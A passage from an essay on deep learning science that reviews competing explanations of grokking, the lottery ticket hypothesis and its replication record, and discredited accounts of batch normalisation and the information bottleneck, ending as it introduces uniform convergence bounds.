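Xu and colleagues turned this explanation into a proof for ridge regression with many features. Under stated conditions, the model fits its training data early, still does badly on new data long afterwards, and eventually generalises. The delay grows in proportion to 1 ÷ weight decay, so reducing weight decay can make it arbitrarily long. In their standard experiment, with 100 examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate of 1 and weight decay of 0.0001, their formulas imply that training error falls below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps, while test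 error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. The delays they measured followed the formulas closely. In two-layer networks, the delay depended on the settings in a similar way, but the match was only qualitative.

Xu and colleagues call this the first complete proof of grokking, but Miller, O'Neill and Bui had already found grokking outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), they showed it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from the similarity between examples. They also induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs.

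Ridge regression has no softmax, and plain gradient descent has no slingshots. It also has no circuits and cannot change its features, so most of the explanations cannot apply to it:

| Explanation | What causes the delay | Strongest evidence | Use outside its first setting | Can it apply to ridge regression? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representations | Useful representations form slowly | Faster learning of representations shortens the delay | Tasks with a known best representation | No |
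| Weight norm | Oversized weights shrink slowly | Changing the norm starts or stops grokking | Images, film reviews and molecules | Yes |
| Fourier circuit | The circuit forms slowly and memorised answers hide it | Deleting everything but five frequencies improves the network | Multiplication, in new coordinates | No |
| Circuit efficiency | The efficient circuit is slower to learn | Ungrokking | Other algorithmic tasks | Only by analogy |
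| Slingshots | Instability comes late | Grokking coincides with them in runs without regularisation | Other networks with adaptive optimisers | No |
| Lazy to rich | Features change late | Partial proofs | Networks with large starting weights | No |
| Softmax failure | Rounding error stops training | Grokking fails without regularisation | Other classifiers that use softmax | No |

None of the explanations marked "No" in the last column is necessary for every case of grokking. Any of them may still be right about transformers, because a mechanism can cause many cases of grokking without causing all of them.

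### Whether the explanations compete

Several of these explanations could be true of the same network because they explain different things. The Fourier circuit is what a network learns in one task. Circuit efficiency is a reason training would favor that circuit, and softmax failure is a reason training may never reach it.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, looked for a common explanation of both phenomena by treating a network as a collection of patterns that it learns at different speeds. In their account, grokking occurs when a fast-learned pattern generalises badly and a slow-learned one generalises well and eventually dominates. Double descent over training time involves a third pattern, a rule of thumb that is learned quickly and works fairly well on new data before overfitting starts.

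Their mathematical model can reproduce both curves, but this is weak evidence because the model has twelve adjustable numbers to fit two familiar shapes. Each of its three patterns has four, for how fast it develops, when it develops, how much of the training data it can fit, and how well it generalises. They have more convincing evidence from testing a prediction that if model size acts like training time, grokking should also appear as a network grows. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 and found that some fitted the training data but failed on the test data, while larger ones succeeded at both.

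Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the circuit efficiency explanation to model size. They found that larger networks can memorise more examples but need fewer to generalise. A transformer of width 64 needed about 3,000 training pairs to generalise on modular addition, while one of width 32 needed about 4,000. From this they predicted that test accuracy would rise, fall and rise again with size (double descent) when data are scarce, but only rise when data are plentiful, and experiments confirmed it. They also predicted that a harder task would make double descent appear with the same amount of data, and it did when they replaced a + b with (a + b)².

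This is a gain in breadth, but it unifies grokking only with double descent on arithmetic tasks. Double descent also occurs in ordinary least squares, where the peak in test error comes from dividing noise by numbers close to zero and involves no circuits.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob tested the idea of different speeds by intervening on training. In a network learning modular addition, they found much larger gradients in some directions than in others, so they changed gradient descent to move equally fast along all the main directions. On modular addition and multiplication, the altered method generalised after only a few passes through the data, while ordinary gradient descent stayed on its plateau for a long time. The explanation therefore led to a way to remove the delay, which a merely descriptive account of two speeds would not have done.

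Even so, the difference in learning speeds can have different causes in different models. Gning and Dohmatob's model has one useful feature, which determines the label but whose signal is very faint, and many irrelevant features that can fit most of the training labels by chance. The weights on the irrelevant features adjust quickly. The useful feature's weight is a product of two parameters, and it grows slowly because the feature's signal is faint. Once this weight is large enough, the model generalises, even without weight decay.

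Weight decay therefore has opposite effects in two of the simplest models that grok. In ridge regression, it ends the delay before generalisation, and stronger weight decay makes the delay shorter. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, it slows the growth of the useful weight, and too much prevents generalisation. The learning curves can look alike, but an experimenter could distinguish the causes by changing the weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the change from lazy to rich training may be another example of fast and slow phases like those in their model.

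In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained real networks on modular addition and found that weight decay was the most important setting. Too little or too much prevented grokking. When Manir and Rupa corrected the training settings, an apparent difference between transformers and simpler networks shrank from a factor of 2.18 to 1.11, although the two kinds of network still used different optimisers.

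Their results also show that small experiments can mislead. One two-layer network was trained five times, changing only the random seed. Four runs grokked, after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth did not grok in the time allowed. Manir and Rupa's claim that four-layer networks consistently fail to grok was true of only one configuration. Wider four-layer networks, trained with a higher learning rate and less weight decay, grokked in all five runs. A researcher who had tried only one of these configurations could have based an explanation on the effect of depth.

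So I think grokking is better understood as a type of learning curve with several possible causes than as one effect with one correct explanation. In each case, the model fits its training data faster than it learns what it needs for new data. On its own, this comes close to restating the definition of grokking. It becomes a theory when someone identifies what changes slowly and calculates how fast it will change before the run, as Xu and colleagues did for ridge regression. Nobody has done the same for the original transformer. In continuing work, *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) treats grokking and double descent together, and *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) links weight decay to feature learning.

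### Delayed generalisation in language models

Grokking would matter more to practitioners if it happened while large language models train, but the original definition is hard to apply there. These models usually train on most of their text only once, and they learn to predict the next word rather than to do the tasks on which researchers later test them, so there is no natural division into training and test examples of the same task.

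Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining*, examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they gave each saved version some extra training to follow instructions and tested it on benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They then matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions. Scores on the questions typically rose after the loss on the matching texts had settled, and the delay was longer for harder material. They called this "local grokking" because it happened at different times for different groups.

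Li and colleagues changed both halves of the definition of grokking. As they acknowledge, a low, stable loss need not mean memorisation, since a model that predicts text well can have a low loss on a passage it hasn't seen yet. They also grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, which partly produces the sharp rise in each group. Their most reusable result may be a way to monitor training. OLMoE sends each word through a few of its many subnetworks, and the routes for different texts became more alike as benchmark scores improved. Developers can measure this similarity without the extra training or the benchmarks.

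Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, objected that the extra training makes it unclear what pretraining alone had achieved, and that Li and colleagues had no held-out split. They used grammar to build a closer substitute for one. They tested whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence such as "The cats sleep" than to "The cats sleeps". If the important phrase from either sentence appeared word for word in the training text, they counted the pair as a training example, and otherwise as a test example.

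They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps. For five kinds of grammar, the main model, with 60 million parameters, reached 80% accuracy on the training examples before it did on the test examples. The delay was usually longer than random splits of the same size would produce. This still compares seen with unseen examples, but the threshold is 80% accuracy instead of a near-perfect fit, and the delay occurs within a 2,000-step run instead of being a plateau of up to a million steps.

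Selection also makes the result look more general than it is. Muckatira and colleagues first removed kinds of grammar that the models learned too early, too late or not at all, which left six, and then dropped the one that showed no delay. Their random splits also don't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that phrases found in the training text tend to contain more common words, and models learn those words sooner whether or not they have memorised the phrase. Comparing seen and unseen phrases made of equally common words would help to distinguish the two explanations.

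## A supported hypothesis with little direct use: lottery tickets

Researchers have known since the 1980s that they can prune a trained network, deleting many of its weights, often 90% of them, without making it less accurate. Training only the smaller network could save computation, but with new random starting weights it usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin found that it could do much better if each remaining weight started from the value it had when the large network's training began.

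### The hypothesis and the procedure

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network (one with no connections missing) contains a subnetwork that can match its test accuracy in no more steps when trained alone from its original random starting weights. Frankle and Carbin measured training time by when the loss on held-out validation data was lowest. Suppose the full network gets there at step j with test accuracy a, and the subnetwork at step j′ with accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some choice of weights to keep satisfies:

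j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and weights kept ≪ all weights

They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. They also conjectured, but did not test, that training finds a well-initialised subnetwork. If this is true, overparameterised networks train so well partly because they contain more candidate subnetworks. The hypothesis itself is only that winning tickets exist.

Frankle and Carbin looked for tickets as follows:

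1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough, then train it one last time.

Each round keeps 80% of the weights, so ten rounds leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The smallest network they tested had 266,000 weights and learned to recognise MNIST digits. With 21% of its weights, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5%, its accuracy was over 0.3 percentage points higher, and with 3.6% it still matched the full network. Three larger networks, with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights, gained 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points in accuracy on CIFAR10 when pruned to their best sizes.

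As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new starting weights. The digit network with 21% of its weights then took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate, so the choice of connections alone could not explain the result. They also checked whether the winning weights started close to their final values, and found that these weights moved further during training than the others did.

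### Sensitivity to the learning rate

The procedure was already fragile in Frankle and Carbin's own tests. On two deeper networks, it found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate of 0.1. It did much better at 0.01 or with warm-up (raising the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training). On one of the two networks, it found none at 0.1 even with warm-up.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, examined the effect of the learning rate more closely. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, they removed 80% of the weights of a 50-layer network in a single round and retrained it from either the original starting weights or new ones. The test accuracies were:

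| Learning rate | Full network | Pruned, original starting weights | Pruned, new starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.06% | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| 0.1 | 93.48% | 91.83% | 91.69% |

The original starting weights improve accuracy by 1.2 points at the low learning rate. At the high learning rate, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and even the network with new starting weights beats the ticket trained at the low rate. An engineer who wanted the most accurate small network would therefore use the high rate and could ignore the original starting weights.

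Liu and colleagues suggested that a low learning rate might leave the trained weights close to where they started. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) found some support for this. The weights that were largest at the start tended to be among the largest after training at a low rate, but not at a high one. This is compatible with Frankle and Carbin's finding that winning weights move unusually far, because weights can move a long way and still keep their order by size.

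Liu and colleagues, who were among the critics, made the broader claim that when engineers prune whole groups of weights, training the resulting small network from scratch works at least as well as fine-tuning it (continuing from its trained weights). *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) attributes this result to a poor learning rate during fine-tuning and reports that, with better learning rates, fine-tuning outperforms training from scratch.

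Ma and colleagues suspected that many tickets had matched the full network only because it was badly trained. With a low learning rate and 78 passes through the data, a 20-layer network reached 88.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its ticket nearly matched it at 87.1%. With 160 passes, the full network reached 89.6% and the ticket only 87.4%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.3%.

Ma and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. On CIFAR-10, a ticket had to come within 0.5 points of the full network at its best settings. It also had to beat a copy of itself with new starting weights by more than 0.5 points, whatever learning rate the copy used, and clearly beat a small dense network with the same number of weights. No ticket clearly passed, although two were on the boundary. Tickets that matched a less well-trained network were common on small datasets, but they found none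 on ImageNet.

These failures do not strictly refute the hypothesis, which claims only that a winning ticket exists. A network with 266,000 weights has 2^266,000 possible subnetworks, and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them. The claim that Frankle and Carbin's procedure finds winning tickets is much easier to test, and the procedure generally failed to find them in larger networks trained at their usual settings.

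### Rewinding to an early training step

*The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a failed attempt to replicate the lottery ticket result on larger models and harder tasks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) confirmed the problem. On ImageNet, the pruned version of a 50-layer network reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and hardly better than the 73.4% it reached from new starting weights.

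They then changed step 4 to reset the surviving weights to their values after a little training, rather than to their starting values. This is called rewinding. The 50-layer network could then match the full one when rewound to a point about 5% of the way through training. For two smaller networks on CIFAR-10, it was enough to rewind to a point 500 to 1,000 steps in, or 1–2% of the way through training.

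*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), an earlier version of this work, had already revised the hypothesis to allow rewinding. In his doctoral thesis, Frankle claims only that typical vision networks contain such subnetworks "from an early point in training". The revision rescued the hypothesis from a failure, but it was not ad hoc, because anyone can test rewinding on a network that was not used to develop the revision. It did give up the most surprising part of the original claim, that a lucky random start is enough, so Frankle and colleagues began calling rewound subnetworks "matching" instead of "winning tickets".

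### Linear mode connectivity and averaging

To find out why rewinding helps, Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network and trained them on the same data in different random orders. They then mixed the two sets of trained weights in varying proportions:

mixed weights = α × first copy's weights + (1 − α) × second copy's weights

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the second copy to the first. The error barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two copies. If the barrier is about zero, the copies are linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues counted the copies as connected if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

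In the fruit shop, all solutions are connected in this way. Prices of 5 and 0 fit the receipt, as do prices of 1 and 2, and so does the average of the two pairs, 3 and 1. In a network with several layers, some solutions may not be connected in this way. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and their product should be 1. Weights of 1 and 1 work, and so do −1 and −1, but halfway between these solutions, both weights are 0 and the network predicts zero for every input.

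When Frankle and colleagues separated the copies at the start of training, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. The barrier disappeared when they separated the copies later, after 3% of training for a 20-layer network and 20% for the 50-layer one. The pruned subnetworks lost their barriers sooner, and at the most extreme pruning levels they matched the full network only when they had no barrier. The low learning rates and warm-up that Frankle and Carbin had needed also removed the barrier.

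This explains the mixed results in earlier papers in terms of one measurable quantity, but it doesn't show that the barrier causes the loss of accuracy. Some other change early in training could produce both. At milder pruning levels, the barrier did not always disappear when the subnetwork began to match the full network.

Linear mode connectivity is also useful for networks that nobody has pruned. Engineers sometimes average the weights of several networks to get a single network that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. For two networks, the average is the midpoint of the line between them, so it should work well if there is no barrier. The experiments suggest that a barrier is less likely when the networks have shared the early part of their training. Model soups, which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022, are averages of models that share a great deal of training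 because they were fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Linear mode connectivity helps engineers judge when averaging will work, but weight averaging is older than the lottery ticket hypothesis.

### Pruning before training

Lottery tickets would save a lot of computation if engineers could identify them without training the full network. Researchers have proposed several ways to prune a network before training. One of them, SNIP, multiplies each weight by its gradient and deletes the weights with the smallest products in absolute value. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared three such methods with deleting the smallest starting weights.

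The methods for pruning at the start of training all generally did better than random pruning, but worse than pruning after training. On one 18-layer network, SNIP could remove 89.3% of the weights without losing accuracy, while pruning after training could remove 96.5%. On the 50-layer ImageNet network, none of them kept full accuracy at levels of pruning where random pruning would have lost it.

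Frankle and colleagues then tested whether it mattered which weights the methods deleted. If a method deleted 30% of one layer and 90% of another, they deleted the same percentages but picked the weights at random within each layer. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. Drawing new starting weights for the remaining connections didn't reduce accuracy either. So the methods were only finding useful proportions to delete from each layer, and their scores for individual weights didn't help. The same changes do reduce accuracy for pruning after training.

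This is the kind of test that the prime-number theory failed, and engineers can reuse it on any new pruning method.

### What the proofs cover

In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved a different statement from Frankle and Carbin's. It is a version of a conjecture from *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without any training. For any fixed target network with bounded weights, a random network with twice as many layers, and enough weights in each, very probably contains a subnetwork whose outputs are almost the same as the target's.

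The main idea is that a large collection of random weights probably contains one close to the weight needed. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.3, and the random weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A given random weight has a 1% chance of being within 0.01 of 0.3. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that none is close enough is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. One can keep a close candidate, delete the rest, and do the same for every other weight.

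The random network in this proof has to be much larger than the target. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, greatly reduced the size required. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) also reduced it, by adding random weights together to approximate each target weight. Twenty random numbers have about a million possible sums, so one is likely to be close to the target weight.

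People often call this the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, since the subnetwork needs no training. But the theorem does not imply that a network of ordinary size contains a winning ticket, and it does not explain how gradient descent trains a network. Jeffares and van der Schaar give the theorem too much weight when they cite it among the evidence that the original hypothesis "holds". Malach and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best subnetwork for every kind of data.

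### Why the tickets found little use

To find a winning ticket with the original procedure, an engineer has to train the full network and then train smaller and smaller versions of it. Ma and colleagues calculated that removing about 90% of the weights takes 1,760 passes through the data if each round takes 160. That is eleven training runs, and the engineer already has a trained network after the first.

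The tickets are also hard to run efficiently. Pruning individual weights leaves zeros scattered throughout the network, but common AI hardware is built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Unless the hardware or software can skip the zeros, multiplying by them takes as long as multiplying by any other number, so a network with a tenth of the weights may run no faster.

Jeffares and van der Schaar quote Frankle as saying on a 2023 podcast that people should not be working on lottery tickets as a research area. He added, "I just don't think its the most interesting problem out there", but thought the paper still had lessons for how to do science. He held the same view in May 2026, when he said in Scallan's interview *Embracing empiricism* that he generally tells people who write about lottery tickets to find something more relevant. He still considers the original procedure the "gold standard"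 and says that the more efficient alternatives find worse subnetworks.

Some researchers still study lottery tickets. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, repeated the experiments on Bayesian networks, which estimate the uncertainty in their predictions and take a lot of compute to train. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, found that the winning subnetworks in their toy networks start with internal features that are already close to the ones they will learn and that interfere little with each other. If this also held in ordinary networks, it would help explain why the starting weights matter, but so far the evidence comes only from toy networks.

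### Influence and citation

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that lottery tickets have been valuable indirectly, by influencing quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits), fine-tuning methods that adjust only a small part of a model, and FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate how a language model relates the words in a text. They cite a source for each claim but do not explain what the later researchers took from lottery tickets.

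Researchers cite earlier work for many reasons, including background and courtesy, so a citation alone does not show that a method descends from lottery ticket research. To show that, one should be able to name something the method uses that its inventors would not easily have found elsewhere.

Several cases meet this standard. Frankle and colleagues report that Renda and colleagues turned rewinding into a pruning method that performs at least as well as standard fine-tuning, and that Morcos and colleagues took subnetworks found with rewinding and reused them on other image tasks. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) uses linear mode connectivity to analyse pruned networks. *LotteryCodec* (2025) bases an image compression method on the strong hypothesis. The method searches a random network for a subnetwork that represents the image. The hypothesis also affected what researchers chose to study. *Ten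 Lessons We Have Learned in the New "Sparseland"* (2023), a handbook for researchers, credits it with reviving interest in networks with few connections.

The case for quantisation and fine-tuning is much weaker. Jeffares and van der Schaar trace both to the intuition that only a small subset of weights is critical, but people had already been pruning networks on that intuition for decades. Frankle and Carbin's new claim was about starting weights, which hardly matter when compressing or adjusting a trained network. FlashAttention fits even less well, because it gains speed by moving less data in and out of memory and does not need to remove any weights. Lottery tickets may still have inspired the inventors of these methods, but we would need their own account, or a borrowed technique, to show it.

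Frankle, however, told Scallan that the lasting impact of the work was its focus on experiments. When he presented it, people objected that he had no theorem, and someone at a job interview asked whether he planned to do anything "principled". He describes the work as a symbol of a wider trend, which seems about right, since Rahimi and Recht had called for "better empiricism" a few months before Frankle and Carbin's paper appeared.

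## Testable explanations that failed: batch normalisation, information compression and generalisation bounds

An explanation can be testable, as Popper required, and still be wrong. The supposed planet Vulcan was one such explanation, and deep learning has three comparable cases. The first is a popular but mistaken explanation of why a single technique, batch normalisation, speeds up training. The other two are much broader theories of why networks work on new data. One was based on the idea that training compresses information, and the other on statistical limits on error.

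### Batch normalisation and internal covariate shift

Each layer of a network takes its inputs from the layer before it. When training updates the earlier layers, the inputs to the later ones change, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) called this change in inputs internal covariate shift and argued that it slows training. They invented batch normalisation to reduce it.

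The method treats each unit (one of the numbers that a layer calculates) separately. It compares the unit's value on one example with its values on the rest of the batch:

output = scale × (value − batch mean) ÷ batch standard deviation + shift

Suppose a unit has the values 10, 10, 14 and 14 on a batch of four examples. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are −1, −1, 1 and 1 before the scale and shift are applied. If an update to the earlier layers changes the raw values to 27, 27, 35 and 35, the normalised values stay the same. Training also adjusts the scale and shift, so it can give the unit another mean and spread if they work better.

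Ioffe and Szegedy tried the method on Inception, an image classifier with 13.6 million parameters, using the thousand categories of ImageNet:

| Network | Learning rate | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalisation only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalisation and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
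| The same, with a higher learning rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's headline figure, 14 times fewer steps, comes from the third row, where the network also had a higher learning rate, weaker weight decay and several other changes. Batch normalisation alone reduced the number of steps by a factor of 2.3, but it also made the higher learning rate possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy gave the original network the same learning rate of 0.0075, its parameters grew too large for the computer to represent.

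There was much less evidence for the explanation than for the method. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network on MNIST digits and plotted the inputs to one typical unit. These drifted a lot without batch normalisation and very little with it, and the normalised network was more accurate. This showed only that stability and accuracy improved together, and the prime-number theory had the same kind of support. But internal covariate shift was never an ad hoc explanation, because it implies that making the inputs unstable again should remove the benefit of batch normalisation.

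### The noise test

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues ran that experiment in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained three versions of an image classifier on CIFAR10: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with it plus random noise added straight after each normalisation layer. The noise had a different mean and spread at every training step, which made the next layer's inputs less stable than in the network without normalisation. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with normalisation alone, and much better than the one without it.

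Even if the next normalisation layer removes part of the noise, the layers immediately after the noise still received unstable inputs. If instability were what slows training, the noisy network should have lost most of its advantage. The lack of normalisation layers may be why the same noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader definition of internal covariate shift, closer to the original concern that each layer has to keep adapting to changes in the layers before it. They calculated the gradient for a layer twice, before and after updating all the earlier layers, and measured how much it changed. Batch normalisation often made this change larger. In a 25-layer linear network, the gradient hardly changed without batch normalisation. Adding it made the two gradients almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

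Their third test replaced the standard deviation in the formula with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. The distribution of layer inputs shifted more in networks with these variants than in networks without normalisation, but they trained about as well as networks with batch normalisation. One variant outperformed batch normalisation in linear networks.

### The smoothness account

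Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation works by making the loss smoother, so that a gradient calculated at one point remains useful a little further on and training can take larger steps. When they moved along the gradient early in training, it changed by almost two orders of magnitude less with batch normalisation than without it.

They also proved a result about adding batch normalisation after one layer while keeping all the weights the same. It limits how steeply the loss can change with that layer's outputs:

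squared gradient with normalisation ≤ (scale ÷ standard deviation)² × (squared gradient without it − two terms that are never negative)

If the scale is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the gradient is at most half as large as it would be without batch normalisation. But the theorem compares the two loss surfaces at the same point. Training with batch normalisation follows a different path through its surface, which may lead to steeper regions.

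*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) tracks sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss at the current parameters, along the path that training takes. In the fruit shop example the sharpness is 10, which is why the swings grew at learning rates above 2/10. When the experimenters trained real networks on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2 ÷ learning rate and stayed near that value. This happened with and without batch normalisation, so batch normalisation did not keep training in smoother regions.

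The same paper reinterprets two of Santurkar and colleagues' plots. In one, at a learning rate of 0.1, the measure of smoothness hovers around 20 (2 divided by the learning rate) both with and without batch normalisation. It fluctuates less with batch normalisation but isn't lower. The other plot, for linear networks, shows a large advantage for batch normalisation, but it measures how the gradient changes over a distance 30 times as long as a training step. Over the length of an actual step, the two networks were equally smooth.

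The smoothness account has held up better than internal covariate shift, but it doesn't yet explain the speed-up. At every learning rate in the 2021 comparison, the normalised network trained faster even though its path was no smoother. The loss surface was smoother further from that path, which may explain why normalised networks tolerate larger steps. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, suggest that batch normalisation might smooth the movement of the weights during training rather than the loss itself. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) disputes a smaller claim by Santurkar and colleagues, that batch normalisation gives training a better starting point.

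Textbooks have been slow to drop internal covariate shift. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes later layers as chasing a moving target, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents batch normalisation as a solution to internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a course text for economists, prefers the smoothness account because it is easier to test, but calls the two views complementary. This gives internal covariate shift too much credit, because it had already failed its most direct test.

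### The information bottleneck

A much more ambitious explanation, learning as compression, came from information theory. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. The roll of a fair eight-sided die contains 3 bits of information, and someone who is told only whether the result is odd or even learns 1 bit.

In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues used this measure to define an ideal summary of some data. If X is the input, T the summary and Y the thing to be predicted, the ideal summary minimises:

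(information T has about X) − β × (information T has about Y)

β sets the weight given to predictive information relative to brevity. They called this the information bottleneck. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) treated each layer of a network as such a summary and tracked its two amounts of information through training.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's main network had 12 inputs, each either on or off. The 4,096 possible patterns were equally likely, so each pattern contained 12 bits of information. The label shared only about 0.99 bits with the pattern, so most of that information was irrelevant to the label. To measure information inside the network, they divided each unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each value fell into. They trained the network 50 times from different starting weights.

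They found that training had two phases. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand passes, the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. They argued that once the training error is small, the gradients are mostly noise, so the weights drift at random and the layers lose irrelevant details. They believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting. They wrote that if the findings held for general networks and tasks, compression and convergence to the theoretical optimum could "explain the phenomenal success of Deep Learning".

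One of their own results already fit this explanation poorly. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed most of the overfitting to compression. Compression could therefore help or hurt, depending on the amount of data.

### Compression with other activation functions

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues first reproduced the two phases using the original code. When they then replaced tanh with the more common ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, the compression phase disappeared. The same thing happened in larger networks trained on MNIST, and with two other ways of estimating information.

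The bins explain why. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh. With a weight of 1, inputs of 0.5 and 1 become 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into different bins. Weights tend to grow during training, and with a weight of 10 the same inputs become 0.9999 and almost exactly 1, which both fall into the top bin. The measurement then treats the two inputs as identical, although the next layer still receives two different numbers. With ReLU, the same increase in weight changes the outputs from 0.5 and 1 to 5 and 10, so they move further apart.

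If a network's inputs can take any value in a continuous range and nothing inside it is random, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is usually infinite. To get a finite value, researchers have to add bins or noise that are not part of the network, and the value depends on which they choose. Saxe and colleagues showed that two linear networks can give the same output for every input and still differ in measured information.

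Saxe and colleagues also tested the other two parts of the theory:

- Compression and generalisation came apart. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed strongly but overfitted, while a linear network generalised well without compressing.
- Randomness was unnecessary. Tanh networks compressed just as clearly when every step used the whole dataset, which leaves no randomness in the gradient.

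One part of the idea survived in a weaker form. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 useful inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The network's total information about the inputs did not go through a compression phase, but its information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. The fall happened while the network was still learning the useful inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards.

### Later defences of compression

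Defenders objected that fixed bins measure information poorly. According to *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019), Chelombiev and colleagues found compression when they used estimators that adapt to the network's values. With weight decay, they found it with every activation function they used. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that only tanh networks compress, but it doesn't restore the link to generalisation, and it gives weight decay a role that random gradients had in the original theory.

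*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed the experiments and found evidence on both sides, depending on how researchers had estimated the information. It concluded that the plots often show geometric compression, in which a layer's outputs gather into tighter clusters, rather than a loss of information. The plots are therefore useful for picturing clusters, but researchers can study clusters without them by measuring distances directly.

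The dispute has continued. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) reports no clear large-scale compression after fitting in an MNIST classifier and suggests that real networks may go through several fitting and compression phases. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) still calls the evidence inconclusive and many earlier analyses unreliable. It studies networks whose units take only two values, where mutual information is finite without added bins. This is a sensible choice, because the theory becomes ad hoc if its defenders can pick a new estimator after every failed experiment.

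### What uniform convergence promises

The third failure involves a much older and more rigorous theory. Suppose we try 1,000 prediction rules on the same 50,000 examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. It may be a good rule, or it may have done well on these examples by luck. Uniform convergence guarantees that, with high probability, every rule in the set, including the one we kept, has nearly the same error on the examples as on new data.

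For a finite set of rules, the guarantee is:

gap between training and test error ≤ √[(ln(number of rules) + ln(2/δ)) ÷ (2 × number of examples)]

Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 rules, 50,000 examples and a δ of 1%, the gap is at most 1.1 percentage points. This kind of result is called a generalisation bound, and it holds for any data, as long as the examples are drawn independently from the same source.

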